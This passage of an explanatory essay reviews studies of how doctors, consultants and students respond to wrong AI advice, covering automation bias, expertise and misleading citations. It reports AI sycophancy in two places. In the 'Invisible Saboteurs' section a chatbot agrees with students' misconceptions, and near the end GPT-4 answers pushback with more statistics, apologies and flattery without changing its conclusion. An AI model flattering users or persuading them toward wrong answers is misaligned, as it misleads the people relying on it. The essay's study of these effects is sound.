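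The researchers randomly assigned half of the doctors to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three assessors, who didn't know which group a doctor was in, scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free advice (22 doctors) | Errors in three cases (22 doctors) | Adjusted difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
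|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Right first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The errors probably did more damage than these averages suggest. The averages appear to cover all six cases, including the three with sound recommendations. If those three recommendations did no harm, doctors lost about 28 points on each case with an error. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The others could not have been misled by it, so the loss among those who consulted it would be roughly 40 points.

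The trial shows that doctors remain vulnerable to wrong AI advice after 20 hours of AI training, but it had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. Untrained doctors might have lost 28 points overall, in which case the course prevented half of the damage, or the same 14, in which case it prevented none. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) includes the trial among evidence too limited to establish how large or lasting such harm is.

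The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better by ignoring the flawed recommendations. An earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, compared 58 trained doctors with and without access to an unaltered language model. Those with access scored 71.4%, against 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. A gain that large could outweigh many errors, though the two trials' scores aren't directly comparable. The earlier trial didn't include untrained doctors either.

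Medical students seem to notice when a chatbot influences their diagnoses, but have trouble telling whether it makes them more accurate. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year students a lecture on what AI can and can't do. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. After using it, 65 were more accurate and 26 were less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. Here too, everyone had attended the lecture, so there was no comparison group without it.

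*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports an experiment that compared trained and untrained users of GPT-4. The researchers gave 373 Boston Consulting Group consultants a business problem chosen because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. They randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after an overview of how to write prompts.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
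|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Score for coherence | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Average time (minutes) | 38 | 31 | 26 |

Consultants who had the prompting overview were right 11 percentage points less often than those who used GPT-4 without it. The published averages imply a confidence interval from 23 points worse to 1 point better, so the overview may have done no harm, but any benefit was probably small. Answers from consultants who had the overview also scored highest for coherence, so a manager would have had less reason to suspect a mistake. But a lesson in prompting teaches people to get more out of a model and need not explain how developers train one, so this result isn't evidence against the value of understanding how models work.

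### Wrong advice from people

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu replied to Qazi and colleagues that wrong information from any source misleads doctors. If so, the trial revealed a weakness in how doctors handle advice in general, and a course about AI may address the wrong problem. The trial can't show whether they are right, because none of its doctors received the same errors from a human colleague.

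In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues asked 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts produced all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

Wrong advice sharply reduced accuracy in both groups of doctors, and the supposed source made no detectable difference. That supports the reply, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference. The radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI had written it, but, as with the warnings about flattery, this lower opinion did not bring a matching fall in influence.

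Where doctors think advice comes from may still matter in some circumstances. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up that used the same materials but gave only correct advice, found that doctors diagnosed more accurately when they thought the advice came from an AI. If this is because doctors follow AI advice more readily, they might also follow wrong AI advice more readily, but the follow-up did not test this.

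### Knowing the subject

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested whether experience in reading breast X-rays protects radiologists from a supposed AI's mistakes. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The supposed AI suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

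| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

When the AI was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. Both groups did equally well when the AI was right, so the very experienced radiologists weren't simply distrusting everything it suggested. Misinformation researchers would call this better discernment. But even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong category more than half of the time when the AI was wrong.

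The radiologists didn't rate the mammograms without suggestions, so some of their errors may have had nothing to do with the AI. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a much smaller study, avoids this problem because its nine participants read the same brain scans with and without AI help. The AI sometimes marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers judged these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

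Other results support this. In Gaube's experiment, 28% of the radiologists rejected both pieces of wrong advice, compared with 17% of the other doctors, who read chest X-rays less often. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate shown to them. Wrong estimates from the AI overturned correct first judgements at a rate of about 7%, and experts with more professional experience relied on the AI less. They all relied on it more when short of time.

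None of these studies could randomly assign experience, and experienced doctors may differ from beginners in age, confidence or willingness to disagree, as well as in knowledge. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) offers a clue to which of these differences matter, because it used an invented disease that nobody could have known about beforehand.

In the first experiment, 105 doctors decided whether to give a drug to each of 60 imaginary patients. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but in both groups 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered. The doctors learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered, so they could have discovered that the labels were wrong.

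Most of the doctors did not. They treated 89% of the supposedly sensitive patients and 56% of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the right answer was 50 for both. Members of the public had made similar mistakes in earlier experiments. General medical training did not make these doctors good at questioning the AI when they had no relevant facts to check it against. This suggests that radiologists resist wrong suggestions because they know what the images should look like.

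Subject experts can also reject AI advice too often. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, ear specialists at professor level accepted 65.8% of AI recommendations that conflicted with their own first diagnosis, while doctors still in training accepted 80% to 84%. The AI was usually right in these disagreements. Across all the clinicians, the final diagnosis was correct in 95.9% of cases where they accepted its recommendation and 31.7% of cases where they rejected it. The professors were right in 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected it. Sánchez describes a similar problem in a trial of written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%.

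### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how 46 physicians in dermatology checked the sources of CORA, an assistant that searches medical texts and shows the passages behind its answer. Each physician first answered each of 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each passage supported it, and could then change their own answer.

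With CORA's help, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. When they disagreed with CORA, their response depended heavily on what they thought of the passages.

| | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted the right answer | 76.9% of 121 | 34.0% of 50 |
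| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 34.8% of 23 | 92.0% of 25 |

When CORA was wrong but its sources seemed to support it, physicians abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof even when it lacks the fact needed to answer the question.

These percentages don't show that citations caused the physicians to give in. The researchers didn't vary the passages at random, and physicians judged them after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have judged the passages more generously. The bottom row is also based on only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, only match their topic, or contradict them.

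The result is still a reason for caution about the common advice to check a chatbot's sources. These physicians knew the subject and had the text in front of them, with the relevant sentences highlighted, but they were checking the assistant's answer against evidence it had selected.

### An assistant that agrees with a user's mistakes

In the medical experiments, the AI usually contradicted doctors who were right. A sycophantic assistant instead supports users who are already wrong, which is harder to notice. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Invisible Saboteurs* with 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. The students had 10 to 15 minutes to repair each of two faulty programs that trained simple prediction models. They used one chatbot that went along with their misconceptions and another that tended to correct them.

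Students achieved an average of 49.3% of the possible improvement in the programs' performance with the corrective chatbot, compared with 4.8% with the sycophantic one. The sycophantic chatbot's result was not clearly better than doing nothing. The reported test implies a 95% confidence interval of about 17 to 72 percentage points for the difference between the chatbots.

Yet students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable, and 17 of the 24 did not notice the sycophancy. One student blamed the poor results on asking uninformed questions. Neither regular use of chatbots nor familiarity with machine learning predicted who noticed, although a study this small could easily miss such a link. The sycophancy did seem to do less harm to frequent users' beliefs about the faults.

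The task was about machine learning, so these students had a little of both kinds of knowledge. They knew roughly how developers train a model, though the models they were repairing were far simpler than a chatbot. This didn't help them notice when the chatbot agreed with their errors, because they would already have had to know that their diagnosis of the program was wrong. One student commented that people who are "well-versed in the field" can easily identify wrong information, but that this wasn't possible in the experiment.

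The comparison probably overstates the harm from ordinary sycophancy. Another model had access to the solutions and told both chatbots what the student had misunderstood, so the corrective chatbot was better informed than a normal assistant would be. The study also had no group without a chatbot and no group of experts, so we don't know whether experts would have noticed more.

### Checking an answer and knowing how it was produced

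There is better evidence that knowing the subject helps professionals resist wrong AI advice than that knowing how language models work does. In several experiments on different kinds of medical images, people with more experience of the task were less likely to follow wrong advice, and in the mammography experiment they still made good use of correct advice. No experiment described here randomly assigned professionals to learn how language models work and then gave them wrong advice. The closest one taught consultants to write prompts, and the training did not improve their performance.

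Suppose a radiologist knows only that an AI like the one in the mammography experiment is wrong in 12 of 40 cases. If she rejects 12 suggestions at random, she can expect to reject between three and four wrong ones and between eight and nine right ones. To do better, she has to interpret the mammograms herself and check each suggestion, because knowing how the AI produces its answers only helps her decide how far to trust it in general.

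Explanations of how an AI reached a particular answer don't necessarily help either. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which clinicians received predictions from systematically biased AI models. The clinicians were right in 61.7% of cases with the predictions alone and in 63.9% with explanations added, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

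People who know that models tend to agree with users have a reason to start by checking the claims they like. But asking the same chatbot may not be a good way to check them. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 consultants who questioned GPT-4's answers to a business problem. When they pushed back, the model first produced more statistics to support its answer, then apologized and flattered them without changing its conclusion. In this case, trying to check wrong advice exposed the consultants to persuasion. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat.

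Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both lay people and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. A doctor who has already written down a diagnosis can compare the AI's answer with it.

The engineer has this kind of knowledge about milk pumps. If the chatbot described the warning signs of a failing pump incorrectly, she would notice at once, without thinking about reward models. She knows much less about how farms buy equipment, so for that part of her plan she needs an estimate from someone who does, preferably before she asks the chatbot for one.
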